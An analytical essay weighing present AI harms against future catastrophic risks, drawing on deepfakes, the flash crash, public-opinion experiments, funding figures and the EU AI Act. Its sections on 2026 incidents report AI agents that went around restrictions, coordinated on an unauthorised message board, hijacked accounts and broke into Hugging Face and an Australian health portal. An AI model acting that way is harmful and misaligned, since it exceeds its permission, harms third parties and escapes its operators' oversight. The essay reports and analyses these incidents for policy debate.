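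Other systems do harm while working as intended. In 2023, schoolchildren in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an app to generate fake nudes from ordinary photographs of more than 20 girls, the youngest aged 11, and passed them around. A youth court later sentenced 15 children to a year's probation. Fraudsters use similar technology. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong made 15 transfers worth HK$200 million (about $25 million) after a video call in which the other participants, including the finance chief, were fakes. Making such software more accurate would make this kind of harm worse.

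Trading programs caused a different kind of damage in the flash crash of 6 May 2010. According to a joint report by the two American market regulators, a mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, tied to the S&P 500 share index. It used a program that set the rate of selling at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

High volume normally means there are plenty of buyers, but much of the volume that afternoon came from fast trading programs passing the same contracts among themselves. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. If such trading raises the volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 20,000, the selling program speeds up from 900 a minute to 1,800, even though nobody new wants to buy.

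At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close, and most of that fall took only minutes. Shares in some sound companies sold for a cent. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading stopped the fall in futures prices, and most prices had recovered by 3 p.m. The exchanges then cancelled more than 20,000 trades. The selling program was probably not the only cause, because a London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to placing fake orders that American prosecutors said had contributed to the crash.

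The programs involved were very narrow, and most did roughly what their owners had designed them to do. Testing each one alone would not have exposed the danger, just as past data did not reveal the risk to the quantitative funds that lost money together in August 2007.

The fourth kind of harm is the newest and comes from general-purpose models. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began with a security test that OpenAI was running on its own agents, models that can take actions such as running programs. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged about 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. One security specialist blamed the test itself, which included roughly 200 impossible tasks, and the agents went around the restrictions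 instead of failing.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of the credentials the company's services use. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models that users download, but when it published the notice on 16 July it had not finished checking whether the agents had reached customers' data. Engadget's *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached other services* reports that the agents also used four accounts on four other services and compromised a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs.

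Another OpenAI agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards, had already hacked a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. It was researching medical spending on 19 June, Australian time, when it broke in and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI had noted the incident by 12 August but did not email the agency responsible until 10 September, 83 days after the breach, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Nobody at the agency saw the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office did not hear of it for nine days.

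OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. If that is right, ordinary hackers have done Australians far more damage. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists earlier breaches, including one in 2024 that exposed the personal and health information of about 12.9 million people. The agent incidents are worrying mainly because no person chose the targets and OpenAI was slow to notice. An opinion article in Financial Express also counts three incidents involving Anthropic's models, three that Google confirmed, and one at Meta.

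### Why "present" no longer means "narrow"

Arguments about AI priorities often set narrow systems that do harm now against general ones that might do harm later. That leaves out half the possibilities:

| | Present | Future |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | The Dutch model that scored benefit applications | A biological design tool that helps someone make a new pathogen |
| General-purpose | The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal | A general system that people can no longer control |

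The bottom-left cell was much emptier a few years ago. In *Fears about AI's existential risk are overdone, says a group of experts*, Agüera y Arcas of Google and three academics could reasonably write in 2023 that many contemporary harms came from AI's limitations rather than its capabilities, giving the examples of models that are easily fooled and generate falsehoods. The harm from the Dutch model fits that description, but the 2026 break-ins do not, because a less capable agent would have failed to get in. Some present harms now grow with capability, as the harms people fear from general intelligence would.

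People most often overlook the top-right cell. A biological design tool is a model trained on data such as protein or DNA sequences that proposes new sequences with the properties a user requests. It cannot hold a conversation. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that a malicious expert would not need general intelligence to develop a new biological weapon, only a model with strong biological abilities. Because AI progress has been so uneven, the first society-wide disaster may come from a system that is superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre in the rest.

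Nobody has yet caused a disaster this way. Once a pathogen had been designed, someone would still have to make it, test it and spread it, which takes laboratory skill that a design tool does not supply. The tool would therefore most increase the danger from people who already have that skill. Within these limits, the argument is still sound, because none of the later steps requires the AI to be general.

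Transformer concedes more than it needs to when it says that loss of control depends on AGI. In July, OpenAI lost control of its agents in a limited way and for a limited time, and they were not AGI by most definitions. Losing control permanently would probably take a much more capable system, but the difference seems to be one of degree.

Even four cells are too few. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, point out that people who call an AI problem "near-term" or "long-term" may mean any of four things:

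- how advanced the AI is
- how far into the future its effects reach
- how certain the harm is
- how extreme it is

These often come apart. Applying them to three of the cases gives:

| | Dutch benefits model | Flash crash | Biological design tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI involved | Existing | Existing | More advanced than today's |
| How long the effects last | Years, for some families a lifetime | Mostly under an hour | Permanent for anyone killed |
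| Certainty | Established | Established, with some dispute about the cause | Speculative |
| Scale | Tens of thousands of people | A national stock market | Possibly millions of people |

The Dutch case involved existing technology with long-term effects. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers neglect this combination, for example by not asking whether today's algorithms could make inequality permanent or change what people expect of privacy.

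The mixture also leads people to argue past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. The researchers Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about how important and feasible it was to work on the danger at that point, which a survey about dates could not settle.

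### The case for dealing with present harms first

The best-known statement of this case was a response to a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks. The letter called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the dangers of large language models, replied through DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. They objected that the letter addressed none of the harm already occurring, in which they included worker exploitation, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands.

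Their reply names people who suffer these harms, including immigrants subjected to automated border controls, artists whose work companies take for profit, and workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems. Scientific American adds employees who lose wages because of the software that manages them. These people can describe what happened to them, and courts or governments can compensate them, but neither is possible for the victims of an event that may never occur.

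The victims also tend to have little power. When agents broke into Hugging Face, the company had engineers working around the clock, outside forensic specialists, and the attention of the world's press. A Dutch parent who received a demand for €30,000 usually had none of these. Another "Stochastic Parrots" author told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). On many moral views, helping someone who is badly off matters more than giving the same help to someone who is not. Prunkl and Whittlestone note that someone with such a view will probably work on fairness whatever they think about the odds of a catastrophe.

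This part of the case is good but does not clearly favour dealing with present systems first. A pandemic caused by an AI-designed pathogen would probably also hit the poor hardest, since they have worse housing and medical care. Its victims would be just as real as the Dutch parents, although nobody can identify them yet.

A more practical reason to deal with present harms first is that people often know what caused them and how to stop them. The Dutch authority could have removed citizenship from the model, told officials why it had flagged a case, and let parents appeal before they had to pay. A five-second pause in trading helped in the flash crash. The claim holds less well for sexual deepfakes, because people can copy an image faster than anyone can remove it. It is weakest for the agents, because engineers can close the particular gap through which an agent entered a website, but nobody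 yet has a reliable way to keep a capable agent within its permission. Much of the research needed on that problem is the same for present harm and future risk.

Gebru, Bender and colleagues also insist that responsibility lies with the people who build AI systems, not with the systems. This usefully corrects much of the reporting on "rogue" agents, because OpenAI chose the test, the agents' safeguards and the monitoring. But their description of "powerful digital minds" as imaginary is harder to defend now. Whether or not the agents had minds, 700 of them coordinated an attack that nobody had ordered. Holding OpenAI responsible does not make it less important to find out how much more such systems could do.

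### Whether fixing present failures prepares people for later ones

Agüera y Arcas and his co-authors go further and claim that reducing today's harms is the best way to reduce any existential risk. They say, for example, that requiring AI systems to disclose information about themselves honestly would protect consumers now and make more advanced systems easier to supervise. The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, then fellows at the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the 2023 statement on extinction risk, give a reason why this might work. They wrote in The Boston Globe that present and future harms have the same basic cause, because companies gain by putting their own interests ahead of everyone else's.

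The 2026 incidents are some evidence for the claim. An independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face user accounts and started probing the site by 13 May, almost two months before the main attack. He and another expert who reviewed his findings told Reuters that acting on these signs could have prevented the July breach, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports. They may be too confident, since warning signs are easier to recognise afterwards. But OpenAI itself has said that, with hindsight, it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

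The victims also learned things from the incidents that would be useful in a faster and more serious attack. Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes, any day of the week. Commercial AI models refused to help it analyse the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so its staff had to use GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own computers. They now advise other organisations to have such a model ready. Australia learned that a warning about a hacked government website could sit unread in an inbox, and its government now plans to make AI companies report such incidents, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

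How much work on present harms helps with future AI depends on the harm. Practice in detecting incidents, reporting them and shutting systems down should be useful against a wide range of future AI, but removing citizenship from a benefits model does nothing to keep a pathogen design from people who would misuse it. The Dutch families deserved a fair system anyway, but someone who wants to reduce the risk of a catastrophe cannot assume that any work on present harms will reduce it. Calling such work "the best bet" is therefore too strong as a general claim, though it may well be true for the agent incidents.

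### Certainty and size

A harm can be certain and still be smaller than an uncertain one. Suppose one measure is sure to save 100 lives, and another at the same cost has one chance in 1,000 of preventing a disaster that would kill a million people. The second saves 1,000 lives on average, so choosing the first because its benefit is certain means saving 900 fewer lives on average.

Agüera y Arcas and his co-authors compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the 17th-century argument that it is rational to believe in God because even a small chance of hell is too terrible to risk. The comparison is a fair objection to arguments that rest on an infinite or astronomical loss, but the loss in the example is a million deaths, which is neither.

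A better answer is that the chance of one in 1,000 is much less reliable than the figure of 100 lives, because nobody has measured it. If the true chance is one in 10,000, the two measures save the same number of lives on average. If it is one in 20,000, the second saves only 50, half as many as the first. People working on a present harm can also check their results and change course, whereas people working on a future one may not find out for decades that their measure was useless.

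This answer makes the comparison uncertain, but it doesn't show that the present harm is larger. The true chance could also be one in 100, in which case the second measure would save 10,000 lives on average. The uncertainty is a reason to demand good evidence for each measure against future harm, and to prefer measures that would also do some good now.

Part of the case for addressing present harms does not depend on how large they are. The Dutch government owed the parents compensation because it had wronged them, and it would still have owed them if the money could have saved more people elsewhere. The same is true of a company whose agents break into someone else's computers. But these duties fall on whoever did the damage, so they are a much weaker guide to where a charity or research funder with no part in it should put its money.

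The duty to repair a wrong also differs from a rule that present harms must always come first. Taken literally, such a rule would postpone all work on future risks forever, since some present harm will always remain. Many people who want action on present harms do not ask for that. In 2023, a working group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, quoted in VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*, held that neglected present harms and uncertain future hazards both needed urgent attention.

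## Whether the two concerns compete for attention, money and people

Many critics think that work on present harms and work on future hazards draw on the same limited resources, which would make it much harder to act on both. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords also said that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

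This distraction claim is about facts, and it could be true of newspaper space but false of charitable grants. It can also mean either that present harms get a smaller share of the total or that they get less than before. If total attention to AI grows by half while the share going to present harms falls from 50% to 40%, those harms still get 20% more attention than before.

### Public opinion

The most direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice.

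Three of the four groups read five headlines, each with its opening lines. One group read about AI as a catastrophic risk, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines, all in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would differ only in what they read about.

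Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various problems, how likely those problems were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The table shows how the catastrophic headlines changed the ratings.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
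| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability that chance alone would produce a change at least this large, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance, and the adjusted P values account for those that would meet that threshold by chance.

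Six of the seven changes for immediate harms are increases, though only one is clearly more than chance. The exception, a fall of 0.42 in Study 2, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and is the paper's best evidence for distraction. It did not recur in Study 3. That study's unadjusted P value of 0.45 suggests a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so its result is compatible with anything from a fall of 0.2 to a rise of 0.4. The simple average of the two studies is a fall of about 0.16 on a ten-point scale. Reading such headlines therefore probably doesn't make people much less worried about present harms, but it could make them slightly less worried.

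Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause immediate harms, regardless of which headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about equally.

The experiments measured opinions after a single exposure to five headlines, not after months of news coverage. Participants also rated each kind of risk separately, so they could give both a 10. Editors and legislatures, however, have to choose between topics because front-page space and hearing days are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the results are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and expertise. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes herself claims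 only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Arvind Narayanan, who used to make the distraction argument, said in 2025 that he had been wrong. He had changed his mind before the paper came out, partly because campaigners on AI safety and AI ethics kept benefiting from each other's work though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) made people choose between messages about AI. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each question showed four random messages, and respondents picked the ones that would most and least motivate them to act, for instance by signing a petition. Each person answered 15 questions, so each message appeared about 3,500 times in total.

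Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, and existential risk ranked last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, but it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

If extinction warnings crowd out other concerns, they ought to win more of these contests. But three messages are a small sample of the possible warnings about extinction, and choosing a message in a survey is much easier than contacting a politician. Trippenbach and colleagues also work for campaign and advocacy groups, and the result supports their recommended strategy of talking about everyday harms first.

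AI of any kind is a low priority for most people. Trippenbach and colleagues also report a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries. When asked specifically, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships, but they ranked AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. Those problems probably draw far more public attention away from both kinds of AI risk than either kind draws from the other.

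### News coverage

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic brought extinction warnings to a mass audience and drew far more coverage than the break-in at Hugging Face. *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that worrying developments had been accumulating without getting the world's attention on their own.

Less than a year earlier, Trippenbach and colleagues had argued that extinction was a poor subject for reaching the public. That now looks too strong, because a sentence in a survey is a poor substitute for a news story about an insider who quits and says his colleagues expect disaster. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks that fear makes the simplest story, and that events earlier in the year, including the break-in, had made people readier to listen. On his account, a present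 harm helped the extinction warning spread.

The difference in coverage is not evidence of distraction, because most of the break-in's thin coverage came in July and August, before anyone outside Coxon's circle had heard of him. His resignation then brought the agents back into the news. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried about* (2026) began with the resignation and then described the agent incidents. Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, likewise used the resignation to report security experts' view that incidents already on record warrant tighter oversight.

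This spillover may not extend to other harms. Rogue agents fit easily into a story about losing control of AI, but someone reading about Coxon would learn nothing about biased benefit systems or sexual deepfakes. Counting stories on those subjects before and after 8 September would be a better test.

In older data, Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose after the wave of extinction warnings in spring 2023. ChatGPT had made people more curious about everything to do with AI, so the rise alone proves little. When general interest in AI was taken into account, more searches for existential risk were associated with slightly fewer for copyright, slightly more for the Algorithmic Justice League (a group that campaigns against biased AI), and no clear change for most other topics. The method could not rule out other causes, but it would probably have detected a large diversion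 of interest.

### Money

Spending on AI safety, the field that tries to keep highly capable AI from escaping control or helping people cause catastrophes, has grown sharply. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million for 2017. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists the main charitable funders and their grants, with figures that add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026.

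Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for $1 billion, more than half of the 2026 total. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The compiler calls many of the numbers best guesses and warns that some money is counted twice, because some funders give through others. The $350 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, comes from doubling its figure for the first half of the year. The list also leaves out safety spending by governments and AI companies.

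The largest comparable commitment on the other side is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations including Ford, Mellon and MacArthur. The coalition will spend $500 million over five years on democracy, education, culture, work and security, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) describes the first grants from the coalition's shared fund, with $8 million for named organisations and $10 million for an open call.

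Humanity AI's average of $100 million a year is about one-eighteenth of the expected spending on AI safety. The true gap is probably smaller, because Humanity AI is one programme and the safety figure covers a whole field. Civil-rights groups, universities, data-protection authorities and consumer regulators also work on present harms, often without a separate budget line for AI. But some of Humanity AI's money will go to arts and education projects that have little to do with preventing harm.

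The categories also overlap. The bulletin counts $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, but some of the foundation's work on AI concerns the technology's effects on young people, which most people would call a present harm.

Even a large funding gap would not show that one side had taken the other's money unless donors were choosing between the two, and mostly they don't seem to be. None of Humanity AI's ten foundations appears among the bulletin's safety funders. Coefficient Giving works in about a dozen areas, so a dollar it adds to AI safety could just as easily have come from one of the others as from AI ethics.

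Funding for work on present harms also grew after the extinction warnings of 2023. In 2021, the Ford Foundation had given the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. It also raised its support for Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year. That November, ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million to work on present harms, and the Humanity AI commitment followed two years later. These grants might have been larger without the competition, but the cuts that some critics feared did not happen at these organisations.

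The total could also keep growing. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, cites an estimate that new philanthropic wealth could support $37 billion to $100 billion of giving a year across all causes. If the estimate is roughly right, this year's expected spending on AI safety is 2% to 5% of what donors could give. Donors have not pledged most of that money, and much of it may never reach any cause.

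### People

The number of trained people is harder to increase quickly than the amount of money. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 1,100 full-time equivalents worked on AI safety in September 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research, and about 500 worked on policy, advocacy and similar tasks. The number in technical research had grown by about 21% a year.

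The analyst used web searches and an AI research tool to find organisations, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. This method misses academics who work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation, and a reader who works in the field thought the true number was significantly higher. Other errors inflate the estimate. Apart Research appears twice in the technical list, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence is counted as 25 people, though someone who works there guessed that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

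The policy list also includes 15 people each at the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which critics of extinction talk would normally count as being on their own side. *Whose Safety?* (2026) handles a similar overlap among research papers by putting work on truthfulness, reliability and explaining AI decisions in a separate category, because both safety and ethics researchers claim it. Nobody appears to have made a comparable headcount of people working on present harms, and the overlap would make such a count hard to interpret.

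Competition for staff is nevertheless more plausible than competition for grants. Dividing the $1.8 billion expected for 2026 among 1,100 people gives more than $1.6 million each. Some of it will pay for computing, and there are now more than 1,100 staff, but money has grown faster than the workforce. Organisations in that position raise salaries and recruit from neighbouring fields.

How much this recruitment hurts work on present harms depends on what the recruits would otherwise have done. A researcher who studies a language model's internal workings might have taken a job making commercial models more capable. The people most useful to the Dutch parents were probably lawyers, journalists and auditors, whom AI safety groups seldom need. Demand overlaps most for people who test models or investigate incidents, whose work is also the most likely to help with both concerns.

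### How to divide a fixed budget

Suppose that the total really is fixed. A foundation has $100 million and must divide it between future risks, which get x million, and present harms, which get y million. It values the result at

a·ln(x) + b·ln(y)

where a and b are how much it cares about each. The natural logarithm, ln, rises by the same amount each time spending doubles, so going from $1 million to $2 million is worth as much as going from $40 million to $80 million. This is a simple way to represent diminishing returns, which are common because sensible funders pay for the best projects first.

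An extra million adds about a/x to the value if it goes to future risks and b/y if it goes to present harms. If these amounts differ, the foundation can do better by moving money to the cause with the larger one. The best division is therefore where a/x = b/y, which gives future risks a share of a/(a + b).

If returns were constant, each million spent on a cause would do as much good as the last. The total value would be a·x + b·y, where x and y are the amounts spent on the two causes, and a and b are the good done per unit of spending on each. The whole budget should then go to the cause that does more good per unit, even if the difference is slight.

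| Ratio of a to b | Best split with diminishing returns ($ million) | Best split with constant returns ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1 | 52 and 48 | 100 and 0 |
| 4 to 1 | 80 and 20 | 100 and 0 |
| 9 to 1 | 90 and 10 | 100 and 0 |

If each additional dollar spent on a concern does less good than the last, someone can care nine times as much about future risks as about present harms and still want to spend $10 million on present harms. People who argue as though one concern must get all the money are in effect assuming constant returns.

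The formula applies to all donors' combined spending, not to each donor's. If other donors already spend $50 million on each cause, the foundation's $100 million brings the total to $200 million. A foundation with a ratio of 4 to 1 would want $160 million of that to go to future risks and $40 million to present harms. Present harms already receive $50 million, so it should give its whole $100 million to future risks. A donor that funds only one cause may therefore simply be responding to what others already fund.

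The same reasoning gives a rough check on current spending. If $1.8 billion goes to AI safety and $100 million to present harms, an extra dollar does equal good in both only if a is 18 times b. If spending on present harms is actually $1 billion, the required ratio falls to 1.8. Judging whether safety gets too much or too little money therefore requires a better estimate of spending on present harms than anyone seems to have.

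The choice gets easier if some measures serve both purposes. Suppose that a dollar spent on a shared measure does 70% as much for each cause as a dollar spent on that cause alone. The foundation that split its $100 million into $80 million for future risks and $20 million for present harms could instead put $66.7 million into the shared measure and $33.3 million into future risks. Future risks would still get the equivalent of 33.3 + 0.7 × 66.7 = $80 million, and present harms would get 0.7 × 66.7 = $46.7 million instead of $20 million.

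The break-even point is 50%, because a dollar that does half as much good for each cause as a dollar spent on that cause alone is no better than splitting the dollar between them. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest several measures that might exceed 50%, including safety tests before release, independent audits, and protection for whistleblowers. They think public anger about chatbots and teenage suicide could lead to such measures, which would also help against catastrophic risks. But they admit the same anger might produce only age limits on chatbots, which would fall well short of 50% because they do almost nothing about a rogue agent.

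### Whether companies prefer distant risks

The most durable version of the distraction claim concerns companies' motives rather than public opinion. A company may prefer to discuss a catastrophe that has not happened because, unlike a present harm, it has no victims who can sue. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that technology companies use existential risk to appear responsible, which reduces the pressure on them to fix the harm they cause now. Gebru also sees the extinction story as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies.

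*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that companies may avoid studying or publicising findings that would hurt sales or invite regulation. It adds that their occasional reports on harm focus almost entirely on malicious users and ignore profit-driven uses that may do as much damage.

This is better evidence that reporting on fraud and hacking by malicious users diverts attention from harm the company itself is to blame for. Such reporting doesn't divert attention to the distant future, because the fraud and hacking are happening now. Extinction warnings don't fit this pattern well, because a company that warns about losing control of its own AI is describing a disaster that would be its fault.

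Many of the industry's leaders do not welcome talk of extinction, as they should if the industry had chosen it as a shield. The investor Marc Andreessen has dismissed fears of both mass unemployment and extinction. According to TPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman founded a political fund that campaigns against candidates who favour regulating AI. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. But NPR reports that OpenAI's chief scientist says the race to build more powerful AI needs to slow down or stop, so leaders disagree even within one company.

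Some critics say the warnings are meant to bring in rules that only the biggest companies can afford to follow. That may be true, but the aim would then be to keep out competitors rather than to hide present harm. The warnings also carry a large risk for the companies. After Coxon's resignation, Senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate pause in AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence. He did so alongside Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, who has campaigned on job losses and child safety. In that case, fear of extinction and anger about nearer harms led to a joint demand for restrictions, which a company trying to avoid liability would be unlikely to want.

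Some executives may still find it more comfortable to discuss the far future than a recent lawsuit. But companies would have the same reason to avoid studying the harm their products cause even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction, so persuading people to stop discussing extinction would not solve the problem. Giving outside researchers access to data on how people use the products, and on what goes wrong, would address it more directly.

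## Laws and safety measures for specialised and general systems

Work on present harms and preparation for general intelligence could also compete in law-making, because parliaments pass few laws on AI and each can take years. The European Union's AI Act is a useful test of this because it regulates both specialised systems and general-purpose models. In 2026, the EU postponed many of the rules for specialised systems but not those for general-purpose models.

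### The AI Act's two tracks

The first track depends on what a system is for. The Act lists uses that count as "high-risk", including education, hiring and decisions about welfare benefits. In employment, the list reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu covers systems intended to target job adverts, filter applications, evaluate candidates, or make decisions about existing workers.

The same language model can therefore fall into different legal categories. In the European Commission's *Employment* guidance, a system that scores and ranks applicants is high-risk. One that schedules interviews is exempt because it performs a "narrow procedural task", and one that helps applicants tailor their own CVs is outside the high-risk category altogether. "Narrow" here means that the task has little influence on who gets the job, not that the system is narrow AI, since a very general model could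 do the scheduling.

An employer cannot avoid the rules just by having a person sign off each decision. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a tool may still be high-risk if its output heavily influences which candidates advance.

The second track depends on how broad a model's abilities are. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) quotes the full legal definition, which covers a model that "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. Every developer of such a model has some duties, and developers of models with "systemic risk" have more.

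The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the threshold for the extra duties. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication). Training a language model takes roughly six operations per weight per token. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

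Those two models would probably be about equally dangerous, so a threshold alone would be a poor rule. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it, and it can change the threshold as training methods improve.

The Act's rules for general-purpose AI partly concern present harms, because systemic risk covers more than the risk from AGI. Its definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* includes actual or foreseeable damage to public health, security and fundamental rights. Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions discrimination and disinformation as well as biological weapons and loss of control.

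The two tracks leave gaps. A biological design tool is not general enough for the second track, and designing proteins is not on the list of high-risk uses, so probably neither track covers it. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research before they go on the market. This might exempt a model that a company keeps in-house to speed up its own AI research, the kind of model the feedback argument is about. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a model used internally can be covered if the process it is used for is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights.

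### One hiring tool under both sets of rules

Suppose a software firm uses the model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to build a tool that ranks job applicants. It sells the tool to Halden Tools, the invented toolmaker, which uses it to hire and promote staff in Germany. The model's developer, the software firm and Halden Tools all have duties under the Act. The table draws on the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *What the EU AI Act Means for Staffing Businesses* (2026), and, for the employer's duties, the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

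| Company | Why it has duties | Main duties | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Its model is general-purpose and above the threshold | Document the model, adopt a copyright policy, summarise the training content, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | 2 August 2025 |
| Software firm | It sells a tool for ranking applicants | Assess risks, test for bias, document the tool, make human oversight possible | 2 December 2027 |
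| Halden Tools | It uses the tool at work | Tell affected workers and their representatives beforehand, oversee and monitor the tool | 2 December 2027 |

If the software firm fine-tuned the model on 200 million tokens of old applications, it would use about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. The Commission's guidelines treat a firm as the provider of a new model if its changes use more than about a third of the original training computation. For this model, that threshold would be 4 × 10²⁴ operations, more than 30,000 times what the firm used. The original developer would therefore keep the duties for the model, and the software firm would be responsible for the hiring tool.

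Neither company could easily do the other's job. The developer cannot test for bias in a ranking tool it has never seen. If the tool marks people down for gaps in employment, for instance, it may disadvantage women who have taken time off to raise children. The software firm probably has nobody who can judge whether the underlying model would help someone make a pathogen. A job applicant therefore gains little from the developer's duties applying on time while the software firm's duties are on hold.

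### Why the EU postponed the rules for high-risk uses

The rules for the hiring tool were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force and postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the rules for AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year, to 2 August 2028. It did not change the timetable for general-purpose models. According to Angene (2026), in *Deployer obligations under the AI Act*, the Commission confirmed on 31 July that it would begin enforcing the Act's rules on 2 August.

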